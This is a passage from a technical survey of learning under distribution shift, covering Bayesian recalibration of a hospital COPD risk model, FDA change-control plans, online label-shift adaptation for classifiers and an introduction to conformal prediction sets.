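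In simulations of ten test problems with 50,000 episodes each, DARLING collected more reward than every method it was compared with, including MASTER. It did so even though most of the problems violated DARLING's assumptions. For the simplest problem, Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER's tests would need more than $10^{19}$ episodes. The evidence for both DARLING and detection augmented learning comes from the research group that developed them.

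### The computation after a small change

After detecting a change, the learner still has to find a new policy. Peng and Papadimitriou (2023) prove in *The Complexity of Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* that this can be slow even when the learner knows exactly what changed. If one action in one state gets a new reward or new probabilities of leading to other states, updating the values of the states takes, in the worst case, almost as many computational steps as there are states. Describing a patient with 30 yes-or-no facts gives more than a billion possible states. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how hard certain logical problems are.

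Adapting is difficult because a change in one state can affect the value of every state that leads to it. Gerogiannis and colleagues cite this result as a reason to prefer restarts, since in the worst case continuous adaptation often takes at least as much computation as starting again. Some problems may still allow faster updates.

A full restart also discards data that is still valid, which the learner then has to replace by experimenting on new patients. GLR-klUCB can instead clear only the record of the action whose rewards have changed, so when one antibiotic's effectiveness changes, the hospital keeps its data on the others. Partial restarts are harder in reinforcement learning, because the data from an unaffected state may still be correct even though the policy for that state has become wrong.

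## Updating a hospital's risk model for lung disease

A hospital that already has a working risk model can keep it and adjust its output as results come in, which is less drastic than detecting a change and starting again. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) study this approach in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* and test it on records of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease that obstructs breathing. Two of the four researchers worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and funded the work.

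In this setting, each patient is one round. The underlying model turns the patient's data into a score, and a much simpler formula, the reviser, turns the score into a probability of disease. The hospital then learns whether the patient had the disease and updates the reviser before the next patient. The underlying model can be a black box, such as a neural network, and may also change over time.

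The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave the actual outcome. A forecast of 5% has a loss of 0.05 if the patient is healthy and 3.0 if the patient has the disease. Forecasting 50% for everyone gives a loss of 0.69 per patient.

### Type I and Type II regret

In statistics, a Type I error means rejecting a hypothesis that is true, and a Type II error means keeping one that is false. Feng and colleagues treat "leave the model alone" as the hypothesis. Write $\ell_t$ for the learner's loss on patient $t$, $\ell_t^{\text{locked}}$ for the original model's loss, and $\ell_t^{*}$ for the loss under the best sequence of revisions in hindsight, which may change only at a given set of times. Then

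$$\text{Type I regret} = \max\Bigl\{0,\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\ell_t - \ell_t^{\text{locked}}\bigr)\Bigr\}, \qquad \text{Type II regret} = \max\Bigl\{0,\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\ell_t - \ell_t^{*}\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

Type I and Type II regret are both averages per patient, not totals. Type I regret uses the hospital's existing model as its comparator, however good or bad that model is. Type II regret is a form of dynamic regret whose comparator is limited to one family of revisions.

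Controlling only Type I regret does not keep a model up to date, because a locked model always has a Type I regret of zero, however outdated it becomes. Controlling only Type II regret can permit harm unless the limit is near zero, and a learner usually can't meet such a limit when the patients keep changing. A limit near zero would be enough because the Type II comparator could always have kept the original model, so Type I regret is never larger than Type II regret. Suppose the locked model has an average loss of 0.10 and the best sequence of revisions has an average loss of 0.07. A learner with an average loss of 0.12 has a Type II regret of 0.05, so it would satisfy a limit of 0.05 while doing worse than the model it replaced.

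### Bayesian logistic revision

The simplest reviser has two parameters. If $s$ is the underlying model's score, expressed as log-odds, the revised probability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\theta_0 - \theta_1 s)}.$$

With $\theta_0 = 0$ and $\theta_1 = 1$, the forecasts stay the same. Lowering $\theta_0$ by $\ln 2$ halves everyone's odds, which turns a 20% risk into 11%. Setting $\theta_1$ to 1/2 makes the forecasts less extreme, so 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%. Adjusting only these two numbers is called recalibration. A larger reviser can also include patient variables, such as age, or the score of a second model.

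Bayesian logistic revision (BLR) keeps a probability distribution over the parameters instead of a single estimate.

1. Before the first patient, it starts from a bell-shaped distribution, the prior, centred on the parameters that fit an initial set of patients.
2. For each new patient, it averages the revised probability over the current distribution.
3. Once the outcome is known, it gives more weight to parameters under which that outcome was likely, following Bayes' theorem.
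4. The new distribution becomes the starting point for the next patient.

A narrow prior makes the reviser cautious, because it takes many outcomes to move the distribution away from the original model.

### Why the locked model is hard to lose to

It is easiest to see the source of the Type I guarantee when there is only a short list of candidate revisions. Suppose the original model is on the list with a starting weight of $w$. Multiplying the Bayesian forecaster's probabilities for all the outcomes, one patient after another, gives a weighted average of what the candidates would have given to the whole sequence. This average is at least $w$ times the original model's probability. Taking negative logarithms,

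$$\text{total loss of the forecaster} \le \text{total loss of the original model} + \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

If the original model starts with half the weight, the forecaster's total loss can exceed the model's by at most 0.69, regardless of how many patients there are or what happens to them.

BLR spreads its weight over infinitely many parameter values, so the original values have no weight of their own. But nearby values predict almost as well. Over $T$ patients, values within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the original lose only a constant amount more in total. With $d$ parameters, they hold a share of the prior of order $T^{-d/2}$, so the extra loss is of order $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln T$. Feng and colleagues make this precise. If $v$ is the sum of the prior variances of the parameters, and $R$ limits the size of the reviser's inputs, the Type I regret of BLR is at most

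$$\frac{d}{2T}\ln\left(1 + \frac{R^2 v T}{d}\right).$$

The proof requires that the reviser can return to the original model, so the original score must remain one of the reviser's inputs. The proof doesn't assume that the logistic formula is right or that future patients resemble past ones.

Ignoring constants, the bound is $(d/T)\ln(1 + T/d)$. For 500 patients, this is about 0.022 with two parameters and 0.36 with 100. A bound of 0.36 is more than half the loss from predicting 50% for every patient, so the guarantee means little for a reviser with many inputs. The bound depends only on the number of patients per parameter, so a reviser with 100 parameters would need 25,000 patients to match the guarantee that one with two parameters gets from 500.

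A narrower prior tightens the Type I bound but slows learning. The table evaluates the bounds, including their constants, for two parameters, 500 patients and $R = 1$. The last column assumes that everyone's odds halve just before the first patient, and shows how much the distance between the old and new parameters adds to the Type II bound.

| Prior variance of each parameter | Type I bound | Added to Type II bound |
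|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0065 | 0.0096 |
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.096 |

In this case, never updating the model would lose at most about 0.06 per patient, so the Type II bound in the last row does not guarantee that the reviser will adapt.

### Allowing the best revision to change

BLR assumes that one set of parameters is right for all patients. If the best parameters change, its Type II bound contains an extra term, the average squared distance between the best fixed parameters and the best parameters for each stretch of patients. Suppose the best $\theta_0$ is 0 for the first half of the patients and 1 for the second half. A fixed value of 1/2 is off by 1/2 for every patient, so the term is of order 1/4 no matter how many patients there are.

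The Markov variant, MarBLR, assumes instead that the parameters change with probability $\alpha$ before each patient, by a random amount whose size depends on a setting $\delta$. When a change seems likely, MarBLR widens its distribution over the parameters, so the latest outcomes count for more. An exact calculation would have to consider every possible history of changes, about $3 \times 10^{150}$ histories for 500 patients. MarBLR therefore tracks only whether the parameters changed before the current patient and before the previous one. It updates a bell curve for each of the four combinations, then merges the four curves into two.

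With the jump from 0 to 1 halfway through 500 patients, and leaving out constants, the Type II bound is about 0.27 for BLR and 0.055 for MarBLR with $\alpha = 1/500$ and $\delta = 1$. MarBLR's Type I bound, however, has an extra term of order

$$d\alpha \ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta^2 T}{d}\right),$$

which doesn't shrink as patients accumulate. For two parameters and 500 patients, it doubles the bound from 0.022 to 0.044. Over 50,000 patients, BLR's bound falls to 0.0004, while MarBLR's stays at about 0.041 if $\alpha$ is still 1/500. A hospital that wants to be ready for steady change has to accept a weaker guarantee against doing worse than the locked model.

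These theorems apply to exact Bayesian updating. The software approximates each distribution with a bell curve, and in practice MarBLR uses a slightly different rule for the size of changes than the one in the proofs. The experiments therefore test close variants of the methods the theorems cover.

### The COPD study

Feng and colleagues replayed 108,002 admissions to the hospitals of the University of California, San Francisco, between June 2012 and December 2020, of which 2,756 led to a diagnosis of COPD. The original model, a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, used 36 predictors, including age, smoking history and medication. The researchers trained it on the first 2,500 admissions, which included 92 cases, and calibrated it on the next 1,000, which included 52. They then tested the methods on the remaining 104,502 admissions in date order, with the revisers updating after every ten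 patients.

The diagnosis rate fell from 5.2% in the calibration set to 2.5% in the later admissions, so the original model tended to overestimate risk.

The study compared three kinds of revision. Recalibration adjusted only the score. A larger revision added age, history of COPD and history of smoking. The third, ensembling, combined the original model with a second model, which the researchers refitted on all earlier data every 270 admissions (about every eight days). The researchers chose the priors so that the Type I bound was at most 5% of the locked model's estimated initial loss.

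In the table, the calibration index measures how far the forecast risks are from the observed rates, with 0 as the ideal. Discrimination (the area under the ROC curve, or AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with COPD has a higher forecast risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Method | Calibration index | Discrimination | Average loss |
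|---|---|---|---|
| Locked model | 1.526 (1.371–1.680) | 0.904 (0.892–0.916) | 0.099 |
| Recalibration, BLR | 0.693 (0.624–0.762) | 0.906 (0.894–0.918) | 0.082 |
| Recalibration, MarBLR | 0.450 (0.411–0.490) | 0.907 (0.895–0.919) | 0.079 |
| With patient variables, BLR | 0.708 (0.647–0.769) | 0.907 (0.894–0.919) | 0.082 |
| With patient variables, MarBLR | 0.460 (0.427–0.493) | 0.909 (0.897–0.921) | 0.078 |
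| Ensembling, BLR | 0.429 (0.401–0.458) | 0.924 (0.913–0.935) | 0.071 |
| Ensembling, MarBLR | 0.482 (0.450–0.514) | 0.925 (0.914–0.935) | 0.072 |
| Refitted model alone | 0.657 (0.624–0.690) | 0.924 (0.914–0.935) | 0.078 |

Recalibration greatly improved calibration but hardly affected discrimination, as expected, because raising or lowering every forecast together leaves the patients in the same order. Only the refitted model ranked them better. Its interval for discrimination slightly overlaps the locked model's, but both models scored the same patients, so a direct test of the difference would be more informative than comparing the intervals.

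The losses look small because COPD is rare. A forecaster that knew the later rate of 2.5% in advance and assigned that risk to every patient would have had a loss of about 0.117. The locked model's loss of 0.099 is only a modest improvement on that, and the fall to 0.071 is substantial.

Feng and colleagues conclude that BLR is sufficient in most settings because it is simpler and usually performs about as well as MarBLR. MarBLR did better at recalibration, perhaps because BLR gives earlier patients as much weight as recent ones while the diagnosis rate keeps falling. In the ensembles, where the refitted model could follow the trend, BLR had the better calibration index.

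The study can't show whether updating the model helps patients, since no doctor saw the forecasts. It also covers a single health system and assumes the diagnosis codes are correct.

### When the refitted model suddenly gets worse

The case for keeping the original model in the ensemble depends on what happens when a refit goes wrong. Feng and colleagues simulated this with 500 patients and 50 repetitions. The second model trained on the latest 75 patients until patient 100, then on only the latest 30, and its forecasts abruptly became worse.

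By then, the revisers relied on the second model, so their forecasts got worse too. As evidence of the problem accumulated, BLR and MarBLR moved the second model's weight back towards zero and recovered. The table compares BLR's average loss over all 500 patients with its loss when the second model was trained on all available data and stayed reliable.

| Patients | Locked model | BLR, reliable refits | BLR, failing refits |
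|---|---|---|---|
| One shift at the start | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.671 |
| Gradual decay of the original model | 0.679 | 0.617 | 0.639 |

Even with failing refits, BLR did better on average than the locked model, but the patients just after number 100 received worse forecasts because of an untested update.

Feng and colleagues note that their guarantee concerns the average, so a revised model can be worse than the original for a while, either after a bad refit or early on, when there is little data. If the original model's loss is 0.6, a 5% margin allows an extra 0.03 per patient, or 15 over 500 patients. That total could come from 15 patients in a row for whom the revised model gives the actual outcome a probability of 18%, when the original gave it 50%. More patients could be affected if the revised model does better than the original on others, because Type I regret lets those gains offset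 the harm.

### Subgroups behind a good average

Gains for one group of patients can also hide harm to another. Suppose an update lowers the average loss by 0.02 for 80% of patients and raises it by 0.05 for the other 20%. The overall average loss falls by 0.006, so Type I regret is zero even though forecasts got worse for the smaller group.

Another simulation followed two groups of patients, A with 20% of the population and B with 80%. The relation between patient data and disease changed at different times in the two groups. The table gives the average calibration index for the locked model and for MarBLR, with and without information about each patient's group.

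| Method | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked model | 1.371 | 0.612 | 0.910 |
| MarBLR, groups ignored | 0.590 | 0.176 | 0.301 |
| MarBLR, groups included | 0.498 | 0.233 | 0.241 |

Updating helped both groups, so this simulation didn't produce the harm described above. But when MarBLR was run without group membership, the smaller group's calibration error was still more than three times the larger group's. Including group membership reduced this gap but made calibration somewhat worse for group B.

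According to Feng and colleagues, Type I regret is under control within a group only if the group has its own reviser, which then has less data. With two parameters, the bound, ignoring constants, rises from 0.022 for 500 patients to 0.079 for a group of 100. For a group of ten, it is 0.36, as weak as the bound for a reviser with 100 parameters and all 500 patients. Rare groups therefore get the weakest guarantees, and a group that nobody defined in advance has no guarantee of its own.

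### When forecasts change the outcomes

The method also requires each patient's actual outcome. Outcomes can arrive late or never, as they can in other deployed systems. In medicine, they can also depend on the forecast itself, which is called performative prediction.

Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of a dangerous complication without treatment and a 20% risk with it. Doctors treat everyone whose forecast is above 30%. The original model correctly forecasts 40% for these patients, so doctors treat them and 20% have the complication. The reviser compares the 40% forecasts with the 20% rate and lowers the forecasts to match. Doctors then stop treating these patients, and the rate returns to 40%.

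The regret bound still holds, but dynamic regret, like other forms of regret, evaluates every alternative on the outcomes that actually occurred, so keeping these patients in treatment does not count in the original forecast's favor.

A diagnosis model can have the opposite problem, because its forecasts affect who gets tested and so can appear to be confirmed. A doctor who sees a high risk of COPD may order a breathing test and find the disease, while a patient with a low forecast goes untested and is recorded as healthy. Feng and colleagues suggest waiting before recording an outcome, so that later visits can correct some missed diagnoses.

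Another option is to predict what would have happened without the forecast. A hospital could withhold forecasts for randomly chosen patients, or apply causal inference methods to existing records. Feng and colleagues warn that both approaches are difficult. Randomisation also yields data slowly. At the 35 or so admissions a day in the COPD study, withholding 5% of forecasts would affect about 12 patients a week, but only one with COPD every three weeks. If the forecasts are useful, patients whose forecasts are withheld also lose the benefit.

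### What regulators allow

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without returning for approval. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises it for manufacturers.

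A predetermined change control plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The previous edition of FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends setting acceptance criteria in advance and keeping test data separate from training data. The data should also represent the patients who will use the device, including identifiable subgroups. These recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action.

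A test before release could have caught the failing refit in the simulation before it affected any patient. A regret bound can't do that, but it complements testing because it covers future patients who differ from those in the test data.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a system that helps to diagnose a form of lung fibrosis, was retrained under such an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the targets for overall sensitivity and specificity set for the original device, and the developers checked that it was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups. Small losses can add up when each version is compared only with the previous one. If a check lets sensitivity in a subgroup fall by two percentage points, five updates could each pass and together lower it by ten. Type I regret avoids this gradual decline because it always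 compares the new version with the original model.

The 2024 edition also covers changes that software makes automatically, known as continuous learning, and changes that differ between hospitals. BLR would count as continuous learning if it ran without human review. For automatic changes, FDA suggests that manufacturers define boundaries, which can protect individual patients in a way that a bound on the average cannot. Suppose a plan lets the reviser change only $\theta_0$, by at most $\ln 2$ in either direction. The predicted odds for any patient can then at most double or halve relative to the original model, and no patient's loss can rise by more than 0.69. But the reviser can't fully adapt if the true odds change by a factor of three.

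Continuous learning had not reached the market when the 2024 edition appeared. An FDA official said at the time that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. Plans for occasional updates were also uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 such devices authorised in 2024, 28 of them with a change control plan. Only 26 of the 168 public summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 73 reported their sex, so outsiders often can't check how a device performs in different groups even before its first update.

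Rules for commercial manufacturers are a poor fit for a model that a hospital builds for its own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Three experts support the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

The FDA is also considering how to regulate medical devices based on generative AI, which can keep changing after release. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper, which sets no policy, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses. One question, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), is whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring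 afterwards. Like the COPD reviser, such monitoring would need reliable outcome data and could detect a harmful change only after it had affected some patients.

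## A classifier whose class frequencies shift and whose labels never arrive

The hospital reviser learned from each patient's actual outcome, but many deployed classifiers never receive one. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that decides whether a patient has flu or hay fever. Each disease's symptoms stay similar all year, but the share of patients with flu depends on the season and on outbreaks, and the model may never receive the correct diagnosis. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sensors that identify wild animals. The mix of species varies with place and season, and labels are hard to collect in time.

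Both are cases of online label shift, in which the class shares keep changing but each class looks the same as in the labelled training data. After deployment the learner sees only inputs and never its own loss, so at first sight it has even less to learn from than a bandit.

### Recovering the class frequencies

Suppose tests on labelled data showed that the model recognises 90% of flu patients and wrongly diagnoses flu in 20% of hay fever patients. This month it diagnoses flu in 34% of all patients. If $p$ is the true share with flu, then

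$$0.9\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.34, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{0.14}{0.7} = 0.2.$$

Only 20% of the patients have flu. Almost half of the flu diagnoses are false alarms, because hay fever is so much more common.

With more classes, the error rates form a confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of class $j$ that the model assigns to class $i$. If $\mu_t$ lists the shares of the model's predictions and $q_t$ the true shares, then $\mu_t = Cq_t$ and

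$$q_t = C^{-1}\mu_t.$$

The method comes from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018). It requires an invertible matrix, because a model that diagnosed flu equally often in both groups could not be used to estimate the mix. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) gives a more general form of the condition, that no class's distribution of inputs may be a linear combination of the others'.

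Even one patient gives an estimate of the share of flu patients that is right on average. A flu diagnosis gives an estimate of $(1-0.2)/0.7 = 1.14$ and a hay fever diagnosis gives $(0-0.2)/0.7 = -0.29$. Neither number is a possible share, but when 34% of diagnoses are flu, they average 0.2. The estimates are noisy, with a typical error of about seven percentage points for 100 patients and about 0.7 for 10,000.

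### Estimating the loss without labels

A classifier's overall error rate is the average of its error rates within each class, weighted by each class's share of the data. The learner can estimate the error rates within each class from the old labelled data, and the current shares from the calculation above. It can therefore estimate the current loss of any classifier, including ones it isn't using, which gives it a noisy form of full-information feedback.

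Suppose it can also use a stricter rule, which misses 30% of flu patients but gives false alarms for only 5% of hay fever patients.

| True share with flu | Error of the usual rule | Error of the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 15% | 17.5% |

The stricter rule makes fewer errors whenever flu's share is below 43%, but this loss counts every error equally. Among 1,000 patients, 20% of whom have flu, the stricter rule reduces false alarms from 160 to 40 and increases missed cases from 20 to 60. If missing a case is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, the learner should keep the usual rule, and the designer has to weight missed cases more heavily in the loss to reflect that.

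Wu and colleagues adjust the model's probabilities instead of choosing between rules. Under label shift, the right probability for class $y$ is proportional to

$$\frac{q_t(y)}{q_0(y)}\,Q_0(y \mid x),$$

where $q_0$ and $Q_0$ are the class shares and the probabilities from the training data. If flu and hay fever were equally common in training and flu's share is now 20%, a 70% probability of flu becomes 37%.

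### Competing with one fixed set of weights

Wu and colleagues' main algorithm uses online gradient descent to choose the weights in this formula. Over $T$ rounds, its static regret is at most $L\sqrt{2T}$, where $L$ is an upper bound on the size of the gradients. They prove no dynamic regret bound. The learner must know $L$ and $T$ to set the step size. They also assume that the confusion matrix is exact and that the estimated loss is convex in the weights. They found that convexity held approximately in their data, but Bai and colleagues object that it can hardly hold exactly, because the classifier picks the class with the highest probability and so its answer changes abruptly.

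In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the stream alternated between 55% dogs and 55% cats for 100,000 rounds. The table shows the average error.

| Method | Period 100 | Period 1,000 | Period 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Best fixed weights in hindsight | 10.3% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Gradient descent | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.1% |
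| Average of the last 100 estimates | 12.2% | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| Average of the last 1,000 estimates | 10.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% |

Gradient descent matched the fixed comparator, as the theorem guarantees, but did little better. The windows did much better when their length suited the rate of change and worse when it equalled the period. On 58,437 computer science preprints in 23 categories, where the shift was real, gradient descent had an error of 25.5%, compared with 27.2% without adaptation and 30.1% with a window of 100.

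### Dynamic regret with ATLAS

Bai and colleagues compare the learner with the best model for each round's true class shares. Their algorithm updates the model's own parameters by gradient descent on the estimated loss. The estimated loss can be non-convex because estimated shares can be negative, but its expected value is convex, which is enough for the proof.

The best step size depends on $V_T$, here the total change in the class shares, which nobody observes. ATLAS (for "adapting to label shift") therefore runs copies with different step sizes and weights them by estimated loss, much as Ader does. For 10,000 rounds it needs nine copies. Its expected dynamic regret is of order

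$$\max\{V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3},\ \sqrt{T}\},$$

and no algorithm can improve on this rate. ATLAS doesn't need $V_T$, but it needs the horizon, limits on the gradients and the decision set, an accurate confusion matrix and continued access to the labelled data.

If flu's share rises from 20% to 80% and falls back once a year, the two classes together add 2.4 to $V_T$ each year. With 10,000 patients a year, the formula gives 621, or 0.062 per patient, ignoring constants. As with the steadily drifting bandit, this average doesn't fall in later years.

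Bai and colleagues' improved version, ATLAS-ADA, uses a forecast of the next class shares, such as one based on the same point in the previous cycle. Its regret is of order $V_T^{1/3}G_T^{1/3}T^{1/3}$, where $G_T$ measures how far the gradients computed from the forecast are from the estimated ones, and a bad forecast leaves the worst-case rate unchanged.

On synthetic data with abrupt periodic shifts, the locked model had an error of 7.9% over 10,000 rounds of 100 examples. Gradient descent with the small step size suited to static regret had an error of 6.2%, ATLAS had 4.3%, and ATLAS-ADA with a periodic forecast had 3.4%. When the class shares drifted steadily, a plain average of all past estimates had a lower error than ATLAS (4.7% against 5.4%). ATLAS and ATLAS-ADA had the lowest errors in a test that used phone sensors to distinguish six ways of moving about.

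### Tracking the frequencies separately

Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, leave the classifier alone and concentrate on estimating the class shares. Suppose the loss changes by at most $G$ times the error in the estimated shares $\hat q_t$. Then

$$\text{dynamic regret} \le G\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat q_t - q_t\rVert.$$

The comparator here is the original classifier, reweighted with the true shares. The problem becomes one of online regression, which means following a moving quantity through noisy measurements. Existing algorithms average the measurements over stretches where the quantity changes little, and they find those stretches without knowing $V_T$. Their total squared error is of order $T^{1/3}V_T^{2/3}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the unsquared errors is at most

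$$\sqrt{T \cdot T^{1/3}V_T^{2/3}} = T^{2/3}V_T^{1/3}.$$

This is the same rate as for ATLAS, but the proof doesn't require a convex loss, so the classifier can be a neural network or a set of decision trees. With $K$ classes, the full bound is of order

$$\frac{K^{1/6}\,T^{2/3}V_T^{1/3}}{\sigma^{2/3}} + \frac{\sqrt{KT}}{\sigma},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix and measures how well the model separates the classes. It is about 0.69 for the flu model. For a model that recognises 60% of flu patients and gives false alarms for 40% of the others, it is 0.2, which more than doubles the first term and more than triples the second.

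The theorem assumes that the confusion matrix and the training shares are known exactly. Estimates from $N$ labelled examples are off by about $1/\sqrt N$, and Baby and colleagues limit the horizon to order $\sqrt N$ so that this error doesn't matter. Taken literally, that limit means 10,000 rounds would require on the order of 100 million labelled examples. They call the condition mainly a simplification, and it does look stricter than necessary. With 10,000 examples, an error of 0.01 per round adds up to about 100 over 10,000 rounds, well below the 621 from the seasons. But the error adds the same amount every round, so the average regret no longer goes to zero.

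Baby and colleagues tested the method over 1,000 rounds of ten examples each. The table shows the error under fast random shifts. The oracle uses the true class frequencies.

| Data | No adaptation | Average of all past estimates | ATLAS | Online regression | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16% | 11% | 13% | 10% | 5.4% |
| Satellite images | 13% | 10% | 10% | 9.2% | 3.9% |
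| Clothing images | 15% | 8.5% | 12% | 7.7% | 3.7% |
| Preprints | 23% | 20% | 21% | 19% | 7.7% |

Online regression did best in every row, but its error was still about twice the oracle's or more. On CIFAR-10, it made about 460 more mistakes than the oracle per 10,000 predictions. When the shifts were smooth and wave-like, the plain average did about as well as online regression.

ATLAS lost to the plain average on three of these datasets, but in Bai and colleagues' test with fast shifts on CIFAR-10 it won by 15.0% to 17.1%. Baby and colleagues deliberately held back fewer labelled examples for adaptation, and found that the competing methods improved with more. ATLAS seems to need more labelled data because it retrains the model rather than just reweighting its output.

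### What later methods add

In *An adaptive transfer learning perspective on classification in non-stationary environments*, Reeve (2024) proves a bound for two classes that holds with high probability at any single test time, and notes that average bounds don't imply it. The bound depends on how smoothly the class shares have changed in the recent past, so it is weakest just after an outbreak begins. It applies to the error rate among patients who might arrive at the test time, not to the diagnosis of any particular patient.

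*Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) also updates the features that the classifier extracts from its inputs. Its loss bound is the regret of Baby and colleagues' method plus the loss the updated classifier would have if it were given the true class shares, so better features lower the bound.

*Fed-ADE* (Park, Joe and colleagues, 2026) adapts models on many devices that don't share raw data. Each device takes larger steps when its average predictions and features change more between batches, which avoids running several copies of the model. Park and colleagues report a dynamic regret bound at the standard optimal rate. One supporting theorem assumes that the model's probabilities stay close to the truth, which a device without labels can't check. They also test the method on shifts in which the classes change appearance, although its loss estimate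 still uses the old error rates.

*Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) applies reweighting, without further training, to CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text. It deals only with label shift, because handling changed inputs at the same time "can be challenging".

*Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (2025) drops the label shift assumption and chooses between models by their accuracy on held-out data from recent rounds, which requires recent labels. Even with those labels, according to the paper, every algorithm unavoidably loses accuracy in rounds that differ greatly from the past.

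### When flu starts to look like hay fever

Suppose a new strain of flu spreads, and many of its patients have the symptoms of hay fever. The model now recognises only 60% of flu patients and still diagnoses flu in 34% of all patients. The correct calculation is

$$0.6\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.34, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.35.$$

The learner still uses the old rate of 90% and concludes that 20% have flu.

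| Among 1,000 patients | Learner's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with flu | 200 | 350 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 140 |
| False alarms | 160 | 130 |
| Error rate | 18% | 27% |

More unlabelled data may not reveal the mistake. Suppose 200 of the 350 flu patients have the old symptoms and the other 150 look exactly like hay fever patients. The model recognises 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, which gives the overall rate of 60%. The clinic sees 200 patients who look like flu and 800 who look like hay fever. It would see the same if only 200 patients had flu and the symptoms had not changed, so no test on the inputs can distinguish the two situations, however many patients it uses.

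Adaptation can also make the damage worse. If flu's true share stays at 20% but the model now recognizes only 60% of flu cases, it diagnoses flu in 28% of patients. The learner treats the missed cases as a decline in the disease. It estimates flu's share as $(0.28-0.2)/0.7$, or 11%, and roughly halves everyone's odds of flu, so it misses more cases. A patient whose probability of flu was 60% now gets 44% and is diagnosed with hay fever, while a locked model would still have diagnosed flu.

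### Checking the assumption

Some violations can be detected from the predictions. With the old error rates, the share of flu diagnoses must lie between 20% and 90%. If it fell to 15% over 10,000 patients, the estimated share of patients with flu would be −7%, which chance could not plausibly explain.

Lipton, Wang and Smola propose a test that compares the frequencies of predicted classes before and after deployment. Under label shift, these frequencies change exactly when the true class shares do. They report that the test can sometimes detect other kinds of shift, but an alarm doesn't indicate which kind occurred. In the example with 350 flu patients, the test would raise no alarm if flu's share had previously been 20%, because the model diagnoses flu in 34% of patients both before and after the change.

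*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains how to interpret a detected change. If the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, a change in the overall inputs must come from a change in class frequencies. If the overall distribution of inputs stays the same, any change must be in how the inputs relate to the labels. The new strain is an example of the second case, and detecting it requires some labels.

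A few labels would be enough here. Laboratory tests on 100 randomly chosen patients would find about 35 with flu, of whom the model had missed about 14, whereas the learner predicts 20 with flu and 2 missed. The patients must be chosen at random because if the clinic tested only those diagnosed with flu, it would confirm 62% of the diagnoses, more than the 53% the learner predicts, and the model would appear to have improved.

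## Prediction sets that adjust themselves to keep a promised error rate

A model that can't reliably name one answer can give a set of answers instead, such as "flu or hay fever" for a diagnosis or "2 to 8 days" for a hospital stay. Conformal prediction turns any model's output into sets that contain the truth at a promised rate, often 90%. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the truth, and a miss is a set that doesn't.

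### How past errors determine the width

Suppose a hospital's model predicts how long patients will stay. The hospital tests it on 99 past patients who were not in the training data and sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 3 days, the hospital adds 3 days on either side of each new prediction, so a prediction of 5 days becomes 2 to 8 days.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the past patients and the new one is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true stay. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the intervals will be wide. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review, adds that when exchangeable cases arrive one at a time, misses in different rounds are independent,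 which makes long runs of misses very rare.

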